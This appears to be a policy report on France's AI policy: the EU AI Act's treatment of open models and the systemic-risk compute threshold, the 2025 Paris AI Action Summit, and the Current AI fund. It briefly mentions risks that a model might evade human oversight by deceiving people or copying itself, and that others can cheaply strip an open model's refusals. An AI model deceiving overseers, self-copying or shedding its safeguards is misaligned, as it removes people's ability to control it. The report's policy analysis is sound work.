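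The guidelines are less clear about bans on dangerous uses. One passage says that the licence should allow use without restrictions beyond credit and sharing terms. A later passage lets developers restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The later passage probably prevails because it is more specific. If so, a licence like Bloom's, which forbids certain uses, might qualify in the EU even though it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Act is also looser than that definition because it doesn't require developers to release training code or data.

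It is stricter about money. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. It includes:

- letting academics use the model for free while businesses pay
- requiring users to buy support before they can get the model
- offering the model only on the developer's own site, behind a fee or alongside advertising
- generally, collecting users' personal data as a condition of access, unless this is strictly for security

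Providers of open models may charge for optional support and for premium versions with more features. This rule suits Mistral's business and is considerably more lenient than the preamble the Parliament adopted in June 2023.

### The systemic-risk tier

This exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The law defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant impact on the EU, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale.

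A model can enter this tier in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. The second is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria it can consider include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the European Commission.

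Designation is especially relevant to small, efficient models. Developers often "distil" a large model into a smaller one by training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total. A distilled model could therefore be highly capable and still fall well below 10^25, and only a designation would bring it into the upper tier.

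A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. The provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the tier by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe.

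Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. It must also prepare the documentation from which open developers are otherwise exempt.

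These duties are the same for open and closed models, but they fit closed ones better. The Commission expects providers to keep reducing risks while a model is in use. A developer can't do this for copies that others run, and will hear of few incidents involving them. Protecting the weights from theft matters before release, but serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

Another problem is that someone who removes an open model's refusals has no duties under this chapter of the Act. The Commission normally treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission justifies this threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risks, which seems to imply that developers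 should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, anyone releasing open weights in this tier ought to test what the model can do without its refusals, though the guidelines don't spell this out.

By September 2026, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model, but hadn't decided whether to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the open-source exemption stops applying at about this model's level. If the model carries systemic risk, publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from any of the documentation requirements.

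The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, this would be 30% of a year's turnover, compared with 3% for a company as large as Google. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that follows the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to show compliance.

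### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula in the guidelines gives a good estimate of the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

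Mistral 7B has about 7 billion parameters. Mistral hasn't published the number of training tokens, but a generous guess is enough here. The largest figure among the Commission's own examples is 36 trillion tokens, which would give:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 operations

That is 15% of the threshold for systemic risk, and the true figure is probably much lower. Mistral would have had to train the model on nearly 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, but about 2.4 trillion tokens would be enough to pass the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.

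Mistral Large 2 is closer to the threshold. It has 123 billion parameters, so it would cross 10^25 at about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Mistral hasn't published its token count either, but Meta trained Llama 3.1, released the same week, on more than 15 trillion. With 15 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 2 would reach 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so this one is too close to the threshold to show whether the model exceeds it.

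The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixtral 8x7B uses only some of its parameters on each token, so using its full parameter count in the formula would overestimate its compute. Developers can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their maximum speed and the average share of that speed they achieved.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, as the Commission admits, but a company can calculate it before training starts. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary,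 and France and Germany had been pressing for a higher one since at least the summer of 2025. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 edition of the law.

### What France won and lost

The non-paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023 makes a convenient yardstick for the result.

| The non-paper | The AI Act | Result for France |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for AI systems, but not for models | Binding duties for models | Lost |
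| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | A code that helps companies show they meet legal duties | Mostly lost |
| A public model card for every model | Documentation for authorities and business customers; open developers publish information on use instead | Partly won |
| The same regime for all developers | Two tiers, normally divided at 10^25 operations | Lost |
| No sanctions until after an observation period and repeated breaches | Fines possible one year after the duties begin, even for a first breach | Lost, apart from the delay |
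| A European body that could help write guidelines and check model cards | An AI Office that can demand information and evaluate models | Lost |
| An easy way for companies to report breaches | A right for companies that build on a model to complain to the AI Office | Won |
| No special treatment for open models | An exemption from documentation below the systemic-risk tier | Gained without asking |

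The outcome was better for France than the table suggests, because most of what France lost matters mainly for models in the upper tier. Below that tier, the developer of an open model needs little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The non-paper hadn't proposed either of these, and rights holders have more reason to welcome them than the French government does. But the model cards it proposed would have included the results of bias studies and adversarial testing. The Act doesn't require these results from open developers in the lower tier, so they have to disclose less safety information than France had proposed.

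France lost almost completely on the rules for models above the threshold. This was the more important defeat for its industrial policy, because a Mistral model that matched the best American ones would normally fall in that tier. A company that publishes models like Mistral 7B can comply with the Act fairly easily, but compliance is much harder for one that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model.

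The non-paper also suggested that European technical standards could fill some of the gaps later. This would help companies because following an official standard, unlike following the Code of Practice, creates a legal presumption of compliance. But by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated that month.

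### Can the authorities stop or withdraw an open model?

Nobody needs a permit to release a general-purpose model in the EU, whether open or closed. A developer in the upper tier has to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, but it can publish the weights without waiting for approval.

*Article 93* still lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It may first hold talks with the provider and make any resulting safety commitments legally binding. The clause on withdrawal doesn't mention systemic risk, so in principle it also covers smaller open models, for instance if a developer persistently ignored its copyright duties. The French authorities can't use these powers or stop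 the Commission from using them against a French company.

It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a model's first release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers its unreleased model. The Commission could reply that the duty to notify it before training is complete would make little sense if the chapter didn't apply until release. No court has decided between these readings.

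The Commission has a stronger legal position when a company sells access to a model before publishing its weights. The model is then already on the market, so the power to "restrict" its availability would seem to let the Commission ask the company to keep the weights private. Meta was in this position with Muse Spark 1.3.

Withdrawing an open model has little effect once its weights are public. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from users or disabling it. The developer of an open model could delete its own download page, ask sites like Hugging Face to do the same, and stop hosting the model itself, but it can't disable copies that people have already downloaded.

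A developer may not have the right to recall copies of a model it has released openly. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that Mistral used for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, grants its permissions irrevocably. As far as the developer's copyright is concerned, people who already hold copies could keep using them and passing them on. The Commission's test for an open licence requires the right to redistribute, which makes a model that qualifies for the exemption hard to withdraw.

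After a withdrawal, hospitals, banks and other organisations that worry about their legal position would probably stop using the model, and newcomers would find it harder to get. But the people the Commission had most reason to worry about would ignore the withdrawal.

Keeping the weights private might be the only effective mitigation if testing before release showed that an upper-tier model could seriously help someone planning an attack, and the developer had no safeguard that users couldn't remove. Article 55's general duty to mitigate systemic risks is broad enough to require this, although the article doesn't mention it.

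## March 2024 to February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

In March 2024, the month the European Parliament approved the AI Act, a commission of fifteen experts gave the French government a plan for AI. The commission favored open models and was impatient with talk of catastrophe. Both attitudes reappeared in February 2025, when France hosted a world summit on AI.

### The AI Commission's report

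The economist Philippe Aghion chaired the commission with Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive whom Macron later chose to organise the summit. The members included Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, its co-founder Cédric O, Yann LeCun of Meta and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. At least four of the fifteen worked for, or owned part of, companies that build large models. The commission also included a trade unionist and several academics, but nobody known for work on extreme risks. The members served in a personal capacity and the report gives a majority view, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what.

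The plan would have cost €5 billion of public money a year for five years, about 0.3% of public spending, according to *Our AI* (2024), the Artificial Intelligence Commission's official English summary. But the Cour des comptes (2025) put the state's AI programme for 2023 to 2025 at €1.1 billion in total, less than a tenth of the yearly rate the Commission wanted.

On open models, the experts recommended support for "an open ecosystem of AI developers". They thought openness would bring transparency and competition, and could make AI more secure because more people could build defences against malicious uses. They asked for legal certainty for open developers and, in the same passage, for more capacity to inspect and evaluate models. They didn't discuss whether some models might be too dangerous to publish.

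The Artificial Intelligence Commission dealt with catastrophic risk in one sentence, which dismissed "horror scenarios" and denied that existing AI systems would wipe out humanity. The denial was correct for the systems of March 2024, but few people who worried about extinction had claimed otherwise. They were worried about later systems. The commission itself expected "rapid and far-reaching advances", including models that could reason and understand the physical world, so the safety of existing systems was a poor guide for a five-year plan.

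In the AI Act, "systemic risk" covers large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the French experts used the term mainly for the concentration of technology in the hands of a few countries, companies or individuals. Openness makes large-scale harm harder to control but counters concentration, so someone who mainly fears concentration will see little reason to limit open models.

*AI: Our Ambition for France*, the French AI commission's March 2024 report, did support some rules. It proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and decide how to audit them. It also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI, with €500 million a year. The Paris summit launched a version of the fund, called Current AI, but did not adopt the binding standards.

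### What France and Mistral signed at Seoul

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government invited other governments to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, and 28 countries, including France, and the EU signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) summarises the signatories' commitment as identifying and evaluating risks, and basing governance on those risks. A week after the summit, France told its EU partners that it opposed any rules on foundation models. The declaration wasn't binding, and French ministers clearly didn't think it required them to regulate models.

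The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and agreed to hold two more summits, in South Korea and France. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, they had widened the agenda to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Safety still took up the most space in the ministers' statement, with six paragraphs, compared with four on innovation and three on inclusivity (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

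France signed both Seoul texts, one for leaders and one for ministers. In the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the risks that a model might substantially help people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds.

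They also recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models". On a plain reading, this includes models with downloadable weights. France had therefore accepted, at least on paper, that governments had a role in managing the risks of powerful open models, but it had not agreed that this required a law.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Mistral was among sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each company promised to assess its models' risks throughout their life, decide which risks were intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the French summit explaining how it would keep risks below that level. If the companies couldn't reduce the risks enough, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according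 to the UK government.

Mistral's Seoul commitments fit badly with Mensch's position of six months earlier, when he compared a language model to a programming language and saw no reason to regulate it separately from its uses. The commitments concern the model itself, before anyone has used it. They were voluntary, unlike a law, but Mistral was still slow to keep them. In March 2025, METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed nine published safety frameworks in addition to three that it had already studied. Mistral's was not among them, but Meta's was, so publishing model weights did not prevent a company from writing a framework.

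### INESIA

France created its own evaluation institute, INESIA, ten days before the summit. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced it on 31 January 2025 and said it would help people understand the models and use AI "in confidence" (Indiplomacy, 2025).

According to LNE (2025), INESIA connects four existing bodies. One is LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory, which had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for tasks such as language processing and robotics. The others are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a small government unit of data scientists who help to regulate digital platforms. These were sensible choices, since France already had experts in testing and didn't need to recruit new ones. But most of LNE's experience was with products that have a specified job,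 such as recognising speech, and testing whether a general model could help somebody make a weapon takes different skills.

In *The AI Race*, the lawyer De Giovanni (2025) says the new institute, INESIA, fulfilled a commitment France made at Seoul. This slightly overstates the Seoul texts, in which governments praised the creation of such institutes but did not promise to create any, so France did more than it had to. However, Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million and its own technical staff, while INESIA had committed none of its money five months after its founding and could hardly have informed the summit's decisions.

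### Five tracks, and where safety went

The summit took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and ended a week of about a hundred public events. Participants came from more than 100 countries. Its organisers had divided the work into five tracks, which the chairman of the foreign affairs committee listed at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025):

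- AI in the public interest
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

Safety in the Bletchley sense came under trust, one of the summit's five tracks, which also covered cybersecurity and the protection of information. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI, led the trust track. The governance track could also have covered severe risks, but it mainly dealt with how the many existing international bodies should fit together.

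The side projects had a similar focus. The French government funded 35 "challenges" for the summit, in fields from farming to liver disease, and published ten headline results. These included a ranking of AI systems by security, for organisations that use them in high-risk settings; a still unfinished tool to detect faked images and recordings in under three seconds; and a comparison of the energy use of more than 200 models. None of the ten concerned weapons or loss of human control. Companies and foundations also used the summit to launch ROOST, a $27 million project to build free open-source tools for protecting children online, which is also useful safety work but does not address those two risks.

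The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley came out on 29 January. Bengio and 95 other experts wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They reported signs that models were becoming more useful for biological and chemical weapons work, and noted that one developer had raised its own assessment of that risk from low to medium. They weighed the benefits of open weights for research and competition against the developer's loss of control over the model. France neither suppressed nor disputed the report, but it built its summit around other subjects. Many safety researchers gathered at a separate conference in Paris a few days before the summit.

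Bouverot had told the committee that the summit's aims were to make AI concrete, with examples from health, industry and education, and to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She said France was betting on open source and its own talent in response to American and Chinese progress. She thought training and experimentation would reduce people's fears, because the more they tried AI, the more they would see it as a practical tool instead of science fiction. That works for fears that come from unfamiliarity, but it doesn't address the concerns of Bengio and his colleagues, who already knew AI well.

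### DeepSeek and the case for open models

On 20 January, three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of their reported cost. In his preface to the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), Prime Minister François Bayrou called DeepSeek a Chinese meteorite that had restarted the AI race. Bouverot thought DeepSeek had shown that open source was a cheaper and more agile route for newcomers, one that Mistral and Kyutai had already chosen.

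DeepSeek showed that a laboratory outside the large American companies could train an excellent model, and publishing the weights helped it win users within days. But the training was cheap because DeepSeek's engineers were efficient, and it would have been just as cheap if they had kept the model private. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the same hearing that DeepSeek had probably understated its costs. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, added that the model wasn't fully open source because DeepSeek hadn't published all its data.

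DeepSeek was also awkward for France because open weights were supposed to help Europe escape dependence, and a Chinese company had just shown that it could supply better ones than Mistral. Bouverot replied that France should develop open models according to its own values, because DeepSeek's gave slanted answers to some political questions. Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing deputy, asked why France didn't block DeepSeek as Italy had. The Italian order concerned DeepSeek's chatbot service and its handling of personal data, so people in Italy could still download the weights and run them on their own machines.

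### The €109 billion and the promise to simplify

At the hearing on 5 February another deputy, Christelle D'Intorni, asked whether France could hope for anything like Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that President Trump had announced in January. Bouverot mentioned public supercomputers and the need for European countries to pool their strength. Four days later Macron announced on television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years, and compared the sum to Stargate. The two sums are similar per inhabitant, at roughly $1,500 for the American project and €1,600 for the French total.

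Most of the money was private, and much of it was foreign. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30 billion to €50 billion for a campus with one of Europe's largest data centres, and the Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion. Together, these made up between 46% and 64% of the total. The pledges were statements of intent, spread over years and dependent on planning permission, grid connections and customers.

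Most of the investment Macron announced was for buildings, chips and power supply. Data centres in France would let French companies train and run models nearby, under French law and with mostly nuclear electricity. But the owners could rent the data centres to anyone, including American companies with closed models, and American firms designed most of the chips. The AI Commission had wanted public money for research, training and computing power. Macron's total was more than four times the size of the commission's five-year plan, but he could direct far less of it.

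On 10 February Macron presented electricity as France's advantage, answering Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He promised to treat AI like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, with a firm deadline and simpler procedures. France could do much of this itself by preparing sites and speeding up permits. He also said that Europe had to simplify its rules and "resynchronise with the rest of the world", which France couldn't do alone.

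Macron didn't say which parts of the AI Act he wanted to cut. In an interview with regional newspapers before the summit, he had warned about some countries having no rules and Europe having too many. The European Commission was moving toward lighter regulation anyway. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised in Paris to apply the Act in an innovation-friendly way. On 11 February the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The same day its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the summit that Europe would mobilise €200 billion for AI.

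Macron also urged television viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot app, instead of ChatGPT. Le Chat is French, but like ChatGPT, it makes users depend on its developer's servers. In his appeals to the public, Macron didn't always distinguish open models from French ones.

### The declaration

The text of the final declaration was ready before the leaders met, so nothing in it was a response to the speeches. EU ambassadors received it for approval on 4 February (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). By 7 February, Council officials were circulating the version "to be adopted", with only a small change to the title (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

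In the first paragraph of the English version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories name three principles for their work: science, solutions and policy standards. They describe the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". They also want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and list openness among the things the new public-interest initiative will support.

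This was a limited diplomatic success for France. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts had promoted open models, and now dozens of governments had endorsed them. But the signatories never define an open model, so a government could count one with published weights and a restrictive licence, or insist on published data too. One of the French government's own summit projects was an "Open Weight Definition", meant to settle part of that question. The phrase about compliance with countries' frameworks also lets any signatory restrict open models under its own law, as the EU does in the AI Act's upper tier.

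The summit statement covers safety in three sentences near the end, about 70 words in total. The signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", meaning mainly disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. The passage does not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to consider before Paris.

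The declaration creates no binding duties for governments or companies, and it doesn't call for any to be created elsewhere. The Council's note classes it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument, which is normal for summit declarations. The signatories recognise the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" and reaffirm an existing UN plan for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The declaration doesn't mention the World AI Organization with binding standards that Bouverot's own commission had proposed.

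| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weapons and evading human control, in some detail | Not mentioned |
| Planned work on them | A scientific report and shared research | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | None |
| Open models | Not mentioned | "Publicly available" models, as a source of risk | A focus for solutions |
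| United States and United Kingdom | Both signed | Both signed | Neither signed |

### The missing signatures and Vance's speech

Counts of the signatories differ because governments kept joining. Business Standard (2025) reported 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61 countries by 13 February. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

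The British government said it didn't sign the declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. It did sign other texts in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. The declaration contains almost nothing on national security, which is consistent with the stated reason. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

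The Americans gave no formal reason. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit and had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The declaration's emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and the UN fitted poorly with his administration's views, which JD Vance, the vice-president, made clear in his speech to the summit on 11 February.

Vance said that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised the EU's rules on privacy and online platforms. He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and that other countries were welcome to build on it. He also advised them against using technology from authoritarian states, an apparent reference to China.

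Parts of Vance's speech resembled French positions. Macron had complained for nearly two years that Europe regulated before it innovated, and he had promised to simplify regulation the day before Vance told European leaders that he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in their discussions. Vance also said that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, which is close to what Mistral's supporters had argued in 2023.

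But Vance wanted fewer rules so that other countries would adopt American technology, while Macron wanted fewer so that Europe could stop depending on it. Macron still thought that AI needed some rules, preferably shared by many countries, to keep the public's trust, and he had brought China and India into the same declaration. Vance rejected international regulation that would constrain American companies. His speech gave France a reason to have its own models, since the government that controlled its main supplier had just said openly that it wanted other countries to adopt American technology.

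The organisers settled on the five tracks in 2024, when Joe Biden was president and his government was supporting work on AI safety. This timing is evidence against blaming the Americans for the declaration's omission of severe risks.

### The critics' case

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on the day it ended. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. If so, governments had little time to prepare. He wanted them to keep democracies ahead in AI, address the security risks of powerful models (including weapons and loss of control), and deal with the disruption of jobs. He also asked them to hold companies to the safety frameworks those companies had promised at the Seoul summit.

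Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, which is a reason to check it against the views of people with less to gain. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits from suspicion of open ones. He also favoured restricting chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Yoshua Bengio, who had just spent more than a year collecting the scientific evidence on AI risks at the request of governments, praised the summit's discussions of health and the environment. But he said the science showed major risks, soon enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had failed to do so. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks, had already criticised a leaked draft of the declaration for omitting them.

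The critics' best point is that a country that wanted to promote open models had a particular reason to settle the thresholds early. Governments had agreed at Seoul to work on thresholds because it is easier to decide what level of danger is unacceptable before a model reaches it. This matters most for open models, because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

### The organisers' case

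The organisers thought the Bletchley summit had been too narrow. They had good evidence that power was already concentrated in a few firms, while a model that could escape human control was still a prediction. According to the Artificial Intelligence Commission, one American company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips that AI needs. Three American companies took 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud infrastructure and applications.

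They could also point to which countries attended. About four times as many came to Paris as to Bletchley, and many of them were poor, had no frontier laboratories, and worried more about lacking access to AI than about catastrophic risk. Nocetti told the deputies that workers in the global South label much of the data on which large companies train their models, while the profits go to the North, and that diplomats had hardly discussed this. A summit on catastrophic risk alone would have offered these governments little.

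France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries, according to the French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The coalition's aim was somewhat at odds with the €109 billion for data centres, though France's low-carbon electricity makes the combination more defensible there than in most countries.

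Finally, the organisers could say that AI was already hurting people. The AI Commission listed biased outputs, leaks of confidential information, copyright violations, cyberattacks and disinformation. These harms deserve governments' attention whether or not one believes AI could cause human extinction.

These are good reasons for a broader agenda, but they don't explain why the organisers dropped severe risks from the declaration. Thresholds like those ministers discussed at Seoul would have affected only the most capable models, most of which belonged to the companies whose dominance worried France. An additional paragraph on chemical weapons would still have left room for disinformation, energy, jobs and languages.

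### "Innovation over safety"

The phrase fairly describes what Macron did on the main stage. He talked about investment, speed and simpler rules, and neither he nor his envoy treated severe risks as a pressing problem for governments.

That description is less accurate for the summit as a whole. Much of the programme dealt with work, the environment and poorer countries rather than innovation policy. Safety had also started to lose its priority at the Seoul summit, where the British and American governments agreed to treat innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside it.

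The phrase also suggests a trade-off that France didn't really face. Proposing a threshold for help with biological weapons would probably not have hurt Mistral in February 2025, since there is no sign that its models were near one. French officials seem to have left the subject out mainly because they thought the risk was remote and a distraction. The AI Commission had taken the same attitude a year earlier. People from Mistral and Meta, two of the companies with the most to lose from strict rules on open models, had helped write its report.

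Governments and companies made uneven progress on the work they had set themselves at Seoul. Bengio's team delivered its report on time. France created an institute, though a limited one. Many of the companies published safety frameworks, but Mistral was not among those METR reviewed. The risk thresholds were the part that depended on governments and had the clearest consequences for open models, but the declaration France wrote for the Paris summit doesn't mention them.

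## Current AI: the fund launched in Paris and what it has paid for

On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a fund for AI projects in the public interest. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) reports that they had $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That target averages $500 million a year, close to the €500 million a year that the French AI Commission proposed for such a fund in 2024.

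### The founders and their aims

Current AI started with seven core partners, listed in the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). They were the French government, the American technology companies Google and Salesforce, the American foundations MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern, and the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland joined as country partners, promising to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, though not necessarily to contribute money.

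France committed €100 million, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about a quarter of the total committed to the fund, but less than a thousandth of the €109 billion in mostly private investment that Macron announced the same week.

The partners set three aims:

- data: give more people access to valuable local data sets, for instance in health, education and the media
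- openness: promote open standards and tools
- accountability: pay for audits of AI systems, more transparency about them, and public involvement in decisions

Computing power isn't among them, although Macron's statement at the launch promised access to "data, infrastructures and computing power". Martin Tisné, the fund's founder, told Kahn he thought the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data rather than computing power. Much of the data researchers need to work on cancer, for example, isn't on the internet, and governments often hold it in forms that outsiders can't easily use.

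Ten technology executives and investors had published an open letter the weekend before, and an eleventh soon joined them. They included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, Patrick Pérez of Kyutai and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Kahn (2025) reported in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* that they wanted governments, companies and civil society to create "public goods" in AI. Specifically, they called for public data sets with privacy protections, incentives for "smaller, open AI models", and research into how AI affects schools, hospitals and home care.

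The signatories wrote that "society must be in charge", but they asked for nothing that would have constrained their own companies. Mensch could sign without changing Mistral's business, since Mistral already published smaller models. Public data sets would also have helped most of the signatories' companies.

### Who runs it

Current AI is a nonprofit, and its funders don't expect a return. "They're not investors, they're funders," says Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive. The $400 million is in commitments that funders can pay over several years, although Kahn described it as an endowment, which suggests money already in the bank.

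Tisné founded Current AI while he was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit and chief executive of the AI Collaborative. France was funding Current AI, and the AI Collaborative was another of its core partners. Tisné's overlapping roles probably helped him assemble the coalition quickly, and they tied the fund closely to the French government at the start.

Current AI took nearly a year to find a permanent leader. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and before that founded littleBits, a company that made electronic building blocks for children and reached 20,000 schools, according to the *Biography* on her website. The fund's direction changed to match her experience. Its founders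 had described a grant-making body at the launch, but under Bdeir it also builds products.

The French government is an important funder, but about three quarters of the commitments come from others, and most of the other core partners are American. The fund's early choices also don't look like an effort by French officials to steer it towards French companies. It developed its first device with India, and its chatbot runs on a Swiss model, even though Mistral publishes its own models and Mensch had publicly backed the fund.

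### Promises and payments

By mid-2026, about seventeen months after the launch, Current AI had paid about $3.2 million to its first four grantees.

| | Amount | Share of the five-year target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $2.5 billion | 100% |
| Commitments at launch | $400 million | 16% |
| French share of the commitments | €100 million | about 4% |
| Grants by mid-2026 | $3.2 million | 0.13% |

Spending $400 million evenly over five years would take $80 million a year. The first grants equal about two weeks of spending at that rate. Current AI also spent money on its staff and its own products, so its total spending was higher.

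Fundraising has also been slow. Current AI gave its total as "over $400 million" in July 2025, and Stanciuc reported much the same figure a year later. To be on track for its target at an even pace, it would have needed about $700 million by then.

A newer American fund, Humanity AI, has moved faster. It also has money from MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, and had awarded $8 million to nine organisations by mid-2026, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply for another $10 million, with priority for open models where a project needs a model. But its job was easier, because funding established organisations in one country takes less preparation than coordinating governments and building new technology.

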